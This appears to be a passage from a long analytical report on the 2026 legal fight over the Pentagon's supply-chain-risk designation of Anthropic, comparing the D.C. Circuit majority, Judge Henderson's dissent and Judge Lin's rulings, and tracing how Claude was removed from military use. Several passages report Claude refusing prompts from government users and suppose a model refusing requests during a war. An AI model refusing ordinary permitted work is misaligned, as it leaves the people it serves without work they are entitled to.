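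Katsas disagreed, relying on the words' ordinary definitions. He took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow," according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA is a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case. On his reading, a supplier poses a risk if it might design a product to refuse to do something the government wants.

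Katsas wrote that he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions," but that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," as quoted in *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a report by the small AI news site Bot Mutiny.

The wording gives him some support. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, the introduction of an unwanted function, and would not have needed the word there if every item already required malice. It also wrote "any person" in § 4713 but "an adversary" in § 3252.

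But these definitions cover nearly every technology supplier. A software company skillfully arranges its product's design, and a program that locks people out after five wrong passwords declines to allow them access. Google and OpenAI also train their models to refuse some requests. If all these suppliers fit the definition, the real limits on the Secretary's power must come from other parts of § 4713, which require him to find that an exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The majority also deferred to him on those findings.

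### The evidence about Claude

In the D.C. Circuit's opinion, Katsas relied first on Anthropic's open acknowledgment that it builds restrictions into Claude. For example, the company has blocked the model from helping to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. It also trains Claude to follow a written constitution. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, had explained that this training teaches Claude to respect values such as "individual privacy and political freedom."

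Katsas treated this training, which Anthropic regards as a safety measure, as evidence that the company controls what Claude will agree to do. The values Kaplan mentioned are also close to Anthropic's reasons for opposing mass surveillance, so it was not far-fetched to worry that the company might one day train a model to act on them.

Katsas added that Claude's restrictions had stopped it from performing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion." Lin had considered Claude's refusals of prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and seen no malice in them, which made them nearly irrelevant under § 3252. Refusals matter more under Katsas's definition, because they deny the user something whatever the reason. But an accidental refusal is still weak evidence of what Anthropic would do on purpose.

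The majority also relied on the dispute over an overseas military operation. Michael had written that an Anthropic executive's question to a contractor raised "material doubts" about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding. According to Bot Mutiny, the opinion cited Anthropic's own exhibits, which included press reports that the company had raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's role in the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Katsas thought the dispute had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

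Anthropic replied that it had no back door or kill switch. Katsas answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber." Lin had addressed this argument by pointing out that the Pentagon tests each version and decides whether to deploy it. But testing doesn't fully resolve Katsas's concern, because if the Pentagon rejected a new version for refusing too much, it would be left with an aging model while its rivals moved on.

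The majority's reasoning is weakest where it moves from Anthropic's contract to Claude's design. The two restrictions were only contract terms, and Anthropic designs Claude Gov to refuse less often. The judges' finding of a manipulation risk therefore rested on a prediction that a company willing to insist on a restriction in a contract might later build it into a model. That prediction is reasonable for a company that trains its values into its product, but it remains unproven.

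The majority accepted the designation partly because it deferred to the Pentagon. Katsas wrote that courts owe the Pentagon "more deference" on questions involving national security assessments, according to CCIA. He also thought that balancing the risks of a new technology was part of the Secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary.

### Alternatives and notice

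Anthropic argued that the Pentagon could have protected itself with less intrusive measures. Katsas replied that Hegseth could choose a "clean break" over the "delay, expense, and uncertainty" of examining every possible use of Claude by each company that contracts directly with the Pentagon.

This practical point is sensible, since one contractor might use Claude to summarize repair manuals and another to analyze intelligence, and the Pentagon may not know about either. But a narrower exclusion nearly always takes more work than a broad one. If that is enough to rule out the narrower one, the requirement to consider less intrusive measures will seldom stop a Secretary who prefers the broadest option.

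Hegseth had also claimed urgency to skip the advance notice that § 4713 normally requires. Anthropic received a notice on March 4. According to its opening brief (Anthropic, 2026), the formal determination was dated March 3 but did not arrive until March 19.

The majority held that any mistake about urgency was harmless. The Pentagon had sent its supporting materials on March 19, Anthropic had answered them, and Hegseth had still refused to change his mind. Katsas wrote that the company could "no longer show prejudice" from the lack of an earlier hearing because it had "already mounted a failed challenge."

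The Supreme Court normally requires someone challenging an agency's decision to show that an error harmed them, and Anthropic could not name an argument it had been unable to make. But Katsas's reasoning would excuse almost any failure to give notice, as long as the agency listened later and reached the same result. By June, Hegseth had publicly called his decision final, signed the designation and defended it in two courts, so he was less likely to be persuaded than he would have been before he decided.

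The judges rejected the due process claim for a related reason. They held that because the Pentagon needed to move quickly, it could exclude Anthropic before hearing from it. Lin had found no urgency. The majority could point to the recent dispute over a military operation, though Lin thought it revealed little. But the 180-day phase-out is as hard to reconcile with their view as it was with the government's argument in San Francisco.

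### The speech or the refusal?

Katsas agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety and that the exclusion was a serious adverse action, but he found "no causal connection between the two." In his view, the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces his reasoning at length.

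He relied mainly on the timeline. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, but the Pentagon took no action against it in 2024 or 2025 and gave it an agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published his long essay in January 2026, and acted only after Anthropic's final refusal on February 26.

Katsas also thought Hegseth's February 27 post supported the government. Lin had treated its attacks on Anthropic's "rhetoric" and "ideology" as direct evidence of retaliation, but Katsas wrote that such language "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether an official acted lawfully. He concluded that the "nub of this dispute was contractual," emphasizing the parts of the post about business, such as Hegseth's demand for access to Claude "for every lawful purpose" and his complaint about a "veto power" over military operations.

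The timeline is good evidence that Anthropic's views alone did not provoke the Pentagon. It is also consistent with Hegseth's threat of a designation on February 24, two days before Amodei's public statement. That early threat is a difficulty for Lin's view. But the timeline does not show whether the Pentagon would have gone this far if Anthropic had refused quietly, which Lin thought was the decisive question.

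The Reason passage also does not discuss the Michael memo's complaints about Anthropic's conduct in the press, which are harder to disregard than Hegseth's post.

Katsas had an advantage over the government's lawyers in San Francisco because he was reviewing a single measure, the exclusion of a supplier from Pentagon work. A dispute over a Pentagon contract can explain that exclusion, but it cannot easily explain the much broader measures from which Lin inferred a motive to punish.

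### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson thought the majority had misread § 4713. Because she concluded that the law did not authorize the exclusion, she did not reach the First Amendment question, according to Reason. The 2-1 vote was therefore a disagreement about the statute. (The case summary on the Clearinghouse's website has her arguing that Anthropic did fall within the definition of a supply chain risk, which is the opposite of her view.)

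Henderson began by noting that "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function." Courts often read a general word in such a list as covering only things similar to the other items. She concluded that the definition refers to "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means." She found support in the law's history, which showed that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors."

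Anthropic had done nothing deceptive. It told the Pentagon which uses it would not allow and walked away from a contract instead of pretending to agree. Henderson wrote that Congress did not mean the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

She also objected that, under what she called the Secretary's "sterilized definition," a contractor becomes a threat as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk a designation.

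Her reading explains the list better than the majority's. If "manipulate" means any skillful control over a product, Congress had little reason to mention sabotage or malicious functions, because both already involve such control. Her requirement of deception is harder to find in the text. A foreign cloud company might openly tell the Pentagon that it will give its home government copies of military files on request. It would deceive nobody, but it would be promising to "extract data," which is very close to what worried Congress about Chinese and Russian suppliers. Requiring a hostile or subversive purpose would cover that company and still leave out Anthropic.

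### Congress's words and the dictionary

Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, examined the history in more detail for the legal publication Lawfare. He argued that the majority had relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's own words support a different reading of the threats the law addresses. He conceded that such history does not settle a case and that some observers had predicted courts would stop using it to interpret laws, but noted that Supreme Court justices of different persuasions had recently looked beyond the text.

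The history gives Anthropic some support, since a San Francisco company arguing over a contract is very different from Kaspersky or Huawei. But legislators often respond to a particular scandal with a law that covers more than the scandal, so a judge could accept everything Frazier said about what Congress feared and still find that Congress wrote a broader law.

Frazier's complaint about the dictionary is stronger, and it does not depend on speeches or committee reports. A dictionary lists what a word can mean, but a judge still has to decide which meaning fits. "Manipulate" can also mean to control something unfairly or underhandedly, as when a trader manipulates a market. In computer security, to "deny" service means to make a system unavailable to its entitled users. That sense of "deny" seems more natural than declining to grant a request, because the word appears next to "surveil" and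 "disrupt" in a law about securing government technology.

CCIA made a related complaint that the ruling had turned a protection against espionage into a way to coerce suppliers. The association represents companies that want to set their own license terms, so it would benefit from a narrow reading of § 4713. Its concern is still fair, because any agency head can use the provision, and license restrictions are common in software.

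Defenders of the ruling can make a good case without questioning Anthropic's honesty. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, argued on the conservative blog Legal Insurrection that the court had agreed with Hegseth on the most important point, that the military does not have to depend on an AI company whose limits might interfere with vital missions. This version of the defense is too easy because Anthropic had always agreed that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude.

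The problem is harder when Claude is inside other companies' products. Suppose a contractor builds a system for planning supply flights and uses Claude to process requests. The Pentagon has no contract with Anthropic and may not know that the system uses Claude. If a later version refuses some requests during a war, soldiers could be left waiting for supplies, whatever Anthropic's motives. Congress gave agency heads a way to exclude a product from an entire supply chain, and the phrase "any person" does not limit that power to companies with bad intentions. Courts are also poorly placed to predict how an opaque model will behave in combat. On this view, the Secretary should decide how much of that risk to accept, because he will answer for the results.

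Thayer, who filed the only outside brief supporting the government in Washington, made part of this argument after Lin's August ruling. He agreed with her that national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review." But he thought she had given too little weight to what the Pentagon must be able to demand from the maker of a critical AI system.

This defense shows why the Pentagon might want broad power to exclude suppliers, but it is less persuasive as an explanation of this decision. The argument applies to every company whose model might refuse a request, yet the Pentagon excluded only the company that had refused its contract terms.

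### Where the two courts part

Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in § 3252. That removed the most obvious conflict between their rulings, but several others remain.

| Question | Lin | The D.C. Circuit majority | Why they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is a supply chain risk? | A risk of sabotage or similar subversion by an adversary | A risk that someone will control a product so as to deny a use, whatever the motive | Different statutes |
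| Can Anthropic change Claude? | Not once it is running, and the Pentagon tests each new version | Yes, when it trains each new version | Emphasis on different parts of the evidence |
| Did Hegseth properly reject less intrusive measures? | No, he named none | Yes, he could choose a clean break | Different demands under nearly identical wording |
| Were procedural errors harmless? | No, the missing steps might have changed his mind | Yes, Anthropic objected later and failed | Different tests for harmless error |
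| Did due process require earlier notice? | Yes, because nothing was urgent | No, because the Pentagon had to move quickly | Opposite findings on urgency |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish speech | Because Anthropic refused a contract term | Opposite inferences from much of the same evidence |

The two rulings conflict most clearly on the law of harmless error. Lin had to follow the Ninth Circuit's strict test, which excuses only mistakes that clearly made no difference. Katsas instead asked whether Anthropic could show prejudice. Under Lin's test, the late notice in the Washington case would probably have counted as a serious error, because nobody can be sure what Hegseth would have done if he had heard from Anthropic first.

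The courts also differ on less intrusive measures. Lin wanted to see which ones Hegseth had considered and why they would not work. The majority accepted a general explanation of why a broad exclusion was easier to carry out. The two laws use nearly the same words on this point, so differences between the statutes cannot explain the disagreement.

The courts mostly agree about the rules on free speech and due process. Both accept that the government may not punish a supplier for its opinions, and that in a real emergency it can act first and hold a hearing later. They disagree about whether officials were punishing Anthropic and whether there was an emergency. The outcomes depended heavily on how much each court deferred to the Pentagon.

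The burden of proof may also have mattered. Lin asked whether speech was a substantial factor, and once she found that it was, the government had to prove that it would have acted anyway. Katsas required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion. He saw no connection, so he never reached the stage where the burden shifts to the government. If he had agreed that speech was even one substantial reason, that shift would have been harder to avoid.

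The results under the two statutes differed at least partly because the courts required the Pentagon to show different things. Lin said that under § 3252, even with the greatest deference, officials needed some basis for suspecting sabotage. The appeals court majority's definition under § 4713 did not require such suspicion, so the Pentagon could win without any evidence that Anthropic was hostile. Facts about training and future versions that are insufficient under § 3252 can therefore be enough under § 4713.

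Lin's court and the D.C. Circuit do not have to follow each other's rulings. A split between appeals courts often leads the Supreme Court to take a case, but a district judge's decision does not create one. For a split to exist, the Ninth Circuit would have to uphold Lin's reasoning.

### The request for rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or before the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the company made four arguments.

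First, Anthropic argued that the majority's reading of § 4713 gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* described the concern as a risk that companies will be punished for refusing Pentagon demands. The phrase "virtually unchecked" slightly overstates this power, since the Secretary must still make written findings, notify Congress and review his decision every year. But those requirements will not restrain him much if courts accept brief findings and defer to his reasons.

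The company next turned to notice, arguing that Hegseth had claimed urgency in "a single conclusory sentence" and that the majority was wrong to call the error harmless.

The due process argument may be the best suited to rehearing. Earlier D.C. Circuit decisions require the government to give notice before a national security designation unless it shows a particular need to act first. Anthropic said it had therefore received "less procedural protection than purported foreign terrorist organizations." A three-judge panel must follow the court's earlier decisions, and one purpose of rehearing en banc is to correct a panel that hasn't. The government can answer that those decisions and § 4713 both allow an exception for urgency. The dispute would then be whether one sentence is enough to establish urgency.

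On free speech, Anthropic again cited Hegseth's attacks on its "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "ideology," and pointed out that Lin had found direct evidence of a retaliatory motive. This argument is probably harder to win at this stage, because the full court would have to draw a different conclusion from the evidence in one case.

Anthropic also told the court that outside groups and individuals had filed fifteen briefs in the original case, all supporting Anthropic. They included former national security officials, 149 former judges, trade associations, civil liberties organizations, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Thayer filed the only outside brief supporting the government. The number of briefs helps show that the case matters to many people, which is one of the grounds for rehearing, but it is weak evidence of who is right.

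The Pentagon declined to comment on the petition. Under the federal appeals rules, the government may respond only if the court asks, and the court ordinarily will not grant rehearing without first requesting a response. Bot Mutiny had seen no response by October 14.

Appeals courts rarely grant rehearing en banc, which requires a majority vote of the active judges. Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the D.C. Circuit would probably grant it here, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

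Three reversals show that the full court is willing to overrule such panels, but not how often it does. To work that out, one would also need to count the rulings for the executive that it let stand over the same eight years, and there are likely many more of those.

A better reason to expect rehearing is that Congress sent all challenges under § 4713 to the D.C. Circuit. No other appeals court can disagree with the panel's definition, so only the full court, the Supreme Court or Congress can change it. The definition will also apply to every agency that uses the law, even in disputes unrelated to AI or the military. Judges who think Katsas reached the right result for the Pentagon might still want to narrow a definition that covers so many suppliers.

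The petition was still undecided when Morse wrote on November 20.

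## What did the rulings change in practice?

Lin's rulings put Claude back on civilian agencies' computers but did not keep it on the Pentagon's. The Pentagon replaced it over about seven months, relying on the Section 4713 designation and its ordinary freedom to choose suppliers. Contractors had to keep their military work separate from everything else. Anthropic's sales grew so quickly in the meantime that it is hard to tell from them how much either designation cost the company.

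### How the Pentagon removed Claude

Within hours of the March 26 ruling, Michael wrote on X that the supply chain risk designation was still "in full force and effect" under § 4713, according to Breaking Defense's *Judge grants Anthropic preliminary injunction but Pentagon CTO says ban still stands*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told the publication that some lawyers thought only the D.C. Circuit could suspend that designation, which would leave Anthropic in much the same practical position as the day before. But he said Lin's order could also be read to stop the Pentagon from enforcing it. The Pentagon treated the designation as still in force, and the D.C. Circuit left it in place on April 8.

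Parts of the military had already given up Claude. On March 20, a Marine Corps colonel said the service would not use it in the Maven Smart System, according to Janes' *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. Maven, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, included prompts and workflows built with Claude Code.

On April 2, the day the injunction took effect, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, reissued her March instruction to remove Anthropic's products. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026), the two memos were almost identical, except that Davies no longer called the company "an unacceptable supply chain risk." She also restarted the 180-day removal period, which moved the deadline from September 2 to September 29.

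The new memo was probably consistent with Lin's order, because the order let the Pentagon switch suppliers as long as it did not rely on the Section 3252 designation. But the memo shows how little the injunction could do for Anthropic inside the department, since Davies only dropped a damaging phrase and gave Claude another 27 days.

The instruction passed slowly down the chain of command. The Air Force did not issue its own order, which was less than a page long, until May 21. In June, the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

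On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers and that Maven had switched "months ago." Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Michael expected to finish the move by the end of the month. On October 5, BBC News reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products.

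The Pentagon had nearly finished removing Claude when the D.C. Circuit upheld the Section 4713 designation on September 25. A ruling for Anthropic would not have required the Pentagon to use Claude again. The decision mattered more to contractors that wanted to build Claude into products for the military.

Michael also said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, because any supplier might fall behind its competitors. This reason for the change had nothing to do with Anthropic's conduct. It is a good argument for having several suppliers, which could have included Anthropic.

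What happened to Anthropic's existing contracts is less clear. The D.C. Circuit wrote in April that the Pentagon had canceled its contracts with the company, and the law firm Jones Walker wrote later that month that cancellations were going ahead. But in the summer, the government's lawyers argued before Lin that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts. They may have meant contracts with other agencies.

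### Civilian agencies restored access

Civilian agencies had cut off Claude in different ways. Leaders at the Department of Homeland Security told staff to set up firewall blocks, several Commerce Department offices removed Anthropic's products, and the Department of Health and Human Services told employees to look for alternatives, according to the August order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

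The injunction reversed much of this within days. The General Services Administration (GSA) withdrew its February announcement that it was dropping Anthropic. GSA said it would offer Claude in its own chat service and return Anthropic to the Multiple Award Schedule, a set of standing contracts through which agencies buy products and services. By April 6, federal workers were receiving notices that they could use Claude again (Swift, 2026, *Federal workers can log back in to Anthropic's Claude following US injunction*).

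In its compliance report that day, the government told Lin it had also directed contractors to reinstate the company's services, according to Mayrell. This is the government's own account, but later reporting supports it. In the summer, FedScoop reported that millions of federal employees had been using ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude under GSA's OneGov agreements, which were about to expire. It did not say how many used Claude.

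GSA's restoration of Anthropic's products is the clearest practical effect of Lin's order, because GSA said it was acting "pursuant to" the injunction. No other event in early April explains why so many agencies changed course at once.

The restored access brought Anthropic very little money directly, because the company had offered Claude to all three branches of government for "a nominal fee of $1" under the August 2025 agreement, according to GSA (2025). Anthropic presumably hoped agencies would become paying customers once the offer ended, which the ban would have prevented. The injunction also helped its reputation. The company said the ruling gave it relief from ongoing damage and gave its commercial partners more certainty, according to Axios' *Judge temporarily blocks Pentagon's ban on Anthropic* (2026).

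### What contractors could do

Before Lin ruled, companies with both military and civilian customers had begun to treat the two groups separately. In March, Microsoft said it would keep offering Claude to customers other than the Pentagon through products such as GitHub, The Jerusalem Post reported. A spokesperson said Microsoft could also keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defense.

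Lin's injunction made that approach safer, because it barred the Pentagon from punishing contractors for purely commercial dealings with Anthropic. But *Federal Court Enjoins Trump Administration’s Anthropic Ban for Government Contractors*, from the law firm Taft, advised "measured caution," since appeals were likely and the government still did not have to buy Anthropic's products.

The safest course after April 2 was to use Claude for civilian customers but not for any Pentagon work. This caution about Pentagon work extended to Claude Code, because the government's assurance to Lin about using it on military software covered only the Section 3252 designation.

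Following that rule could be difficult. On July 9, the Air Force Research Laboratory asked its contractors to find every use of Anthropic's products in their systems. They had to report what they found by August 1 and remove it by September 1, four weeks before the department's own deadline. Even preparing an accurate list could take a lot of work. Breaking Defense noted that software companies often build on one another's products, so a contractor may not know that an application relies on Claude.

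It was also unclear whether the laboratory's request covered a company's purely commercial systems. If it did, it conflicted with the government's assurances in court and with Lin's injunction. The laboratory wrote about modifying contracts, which suggests it meant only military work. But a small company without specialist lawyers might have removed Claude from all its systems to be safe, which is the kind of overreaction the injunction was supposed to prevent.

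Mayrell also advised companies that sell AI to the government to keep clear records, raise concerns early and avoid "unapproved technical guardrails." This was sensible even after Lin's ruling, because a hidden refusal in a military model could look like subversion. The advice became more important in September, when the D.C. Circuit held that a supplier could pose a risk under § 4713 without ill intent.

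Seventeen former US officials from both parties then asked the court to reconsider, warning that its decision would "threaten all defense contractors," as Vincent reported for DefenseScoop on October 21.

### Mythos

Lin noted in August that while the Pentagon was removing Claude, the government kept talking to Anthropic about using Mythos, the company's cybersecurity model, in various sensitive settings.

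Michael said of Anthropic, "They're not going to be a vendor to the Department of War," according to MeriTalk, but he treated the model's cyber capabilities as a separate national security matter. This distinction makes some sense because the government needs to know what a powerful hacking tool can do even if it doesn't trust the company that made it, and it can learn this without depending on that company in combat.

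But the Pentagon's National Security Agency had reportedly begun deploying Mythos, which involves more trust than studying it. The deployment is also hard to reconcile with the October report that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, unless officials made an exception for Mythos or the agency had since stopped using it.

In early September, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklisting of Anthropic despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, described the administration as "not entirely aligned" on the company.

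### The replacement suppliers and their terms

Other AI companies were ready to take Anthropic's place. On February 23, four days before Hegseth's deadline, xAI agreed to let the military use its Grok model on classified systems for "all lawful uses." OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks within hours of Hegseth's post.

According to Scientific American, OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility, then hurriedly added limits on surveillance after its chief executive, Sam Altman, faced strong criticism from inside and outside the company. The magazine described these as the same limits that Anthropic had wanted.

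If that description is right, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI something close to one of the two restrictions it had refused to accept from Anthropic. That would make it harder to argue that such a limit threatens national security. But this depends on the exact wording of the clause. A clause that only repeats existing surveillance law is compatible with "all lawful uses," whereas Anthropic also wanted to rule out some surveillance that might be legal. Amodei thought the difference was large, and in his leaked message to employees he dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's agreement as "safety theater."

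Michael later listed eight companies with agreements to provide AI on classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. He said the whole industry agreed that it had to serve the department "in the same way, except for one." The list shows that the Pentagon still had suppliers after Anthropic's refusal, but not that all eight accepted identical terms. OpenAI's amended agreement suggests there was some room to negotiate.

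The Pentagon also turned to Anthropic's competitors for GenAI.mil, the platform it had been discussing with Anthropic when the dispute began. On August 31, it announced that Grok and ChatGPT were joining Google's Gemini there (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

It is unclear whether the replacements work as well as Claude did. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster, but he had led the break with Anthropic and so had a reason to praise the replacements.

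Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. The official blamed the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, which didn't let users build agents or connect a model to their email. The comparison therefore reflects the Pentagon's software more than its choice of models.

### Changes to the rules

In April, GSA was moving toward approving a standard contract clause that would require AI companies to permit "all lawful uses" of their products, according to Mayrell. The clause would extend the Pentagon's demand to civilian agencies. A company that insisted on restrictions like Anthropic's could then lose the work through ordinary contracting, without being accused of sabotage. Lin's rulings do not prevent this, because she accepted that the government may choose its own contract terms.

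By late July, members of Congress had added language to next year's defense bill that would prohibit the government from designating a domestic company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms, a situation close to Anthropic's. But the proposal would offer limited protection if it amended only § 3252, because the Pentagon could still use § 4713. Officials could also say, as they did in this case, that they acted out of distrust, not because the company refused the terms.

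Breaking Defense described a Trump memorandum on AI as an attempt to avoid repeating the "Anthropic debacle."

### Anthropic's business

When the Pentagon first threatened Anthropic in February, its agreement with the company was worth up to $200 million over two years, and Anthropic had about $14 billion in annual revenue, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). Anthropic's annualized revenue more than doubled in about two months, passing $30 billion by April. All three measures challenged in San Francisco were in force together for just over four weeks of that time.

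This growth is hard to reconcile with the worst fears about the company's survival, at least in the short term. It does not refute Rao's forecast that the measures could cost several billion dollars in 2026 revenue, because a company can lose that much and still grow if demand rises fast enough. Lin's injunction also halted the measures on April 2, so their effect over a full year is unknown.

Rao's lowest estimate assumed that customers would drop Claude only from their Pentagon work, which is roughly what the Section 4713 designation required. Ramasamy had estimated that Anthropic's existing and expected Pentagon contracts were worth more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue. That was about 0.5% of the company's annualized revenue in April, so losing all of it would barely change the total.

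The venture capital firm 1789 Capital, which is associated with Donald Trump Jr., abandoned an investment in Anthropic worth hundreds of millions of dollars because of the dispute. But Anthropic's valuation rose, which Lin attributed to the protection her March order provided.

Lin's explanation is plausible but incomplete. Her injunction removed a reason for customers and investors to stay away, but around the same time demand for AI was growing quickly, Anthropic released new models, and the dispute brought it a great deal of publicity. Two days before the ruling, the government's lawyer had also admitted that Hegseth's contractor ban had no legal force, which may have reassured some customers independently of the injunction.

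Total revenue cannot separate these causes. A better test would compare Anthropic's sales to companies with Pentagon contracts against its sales to similar companies without them, before and after April 2. If the injunction made a large difference, sales to the contractors should have fallen in March and recovered later in the spring, at least for their commercial work. The result would still be hard to interpret, because the Section 4713 designation continued to discourage the same companies from using Claude.
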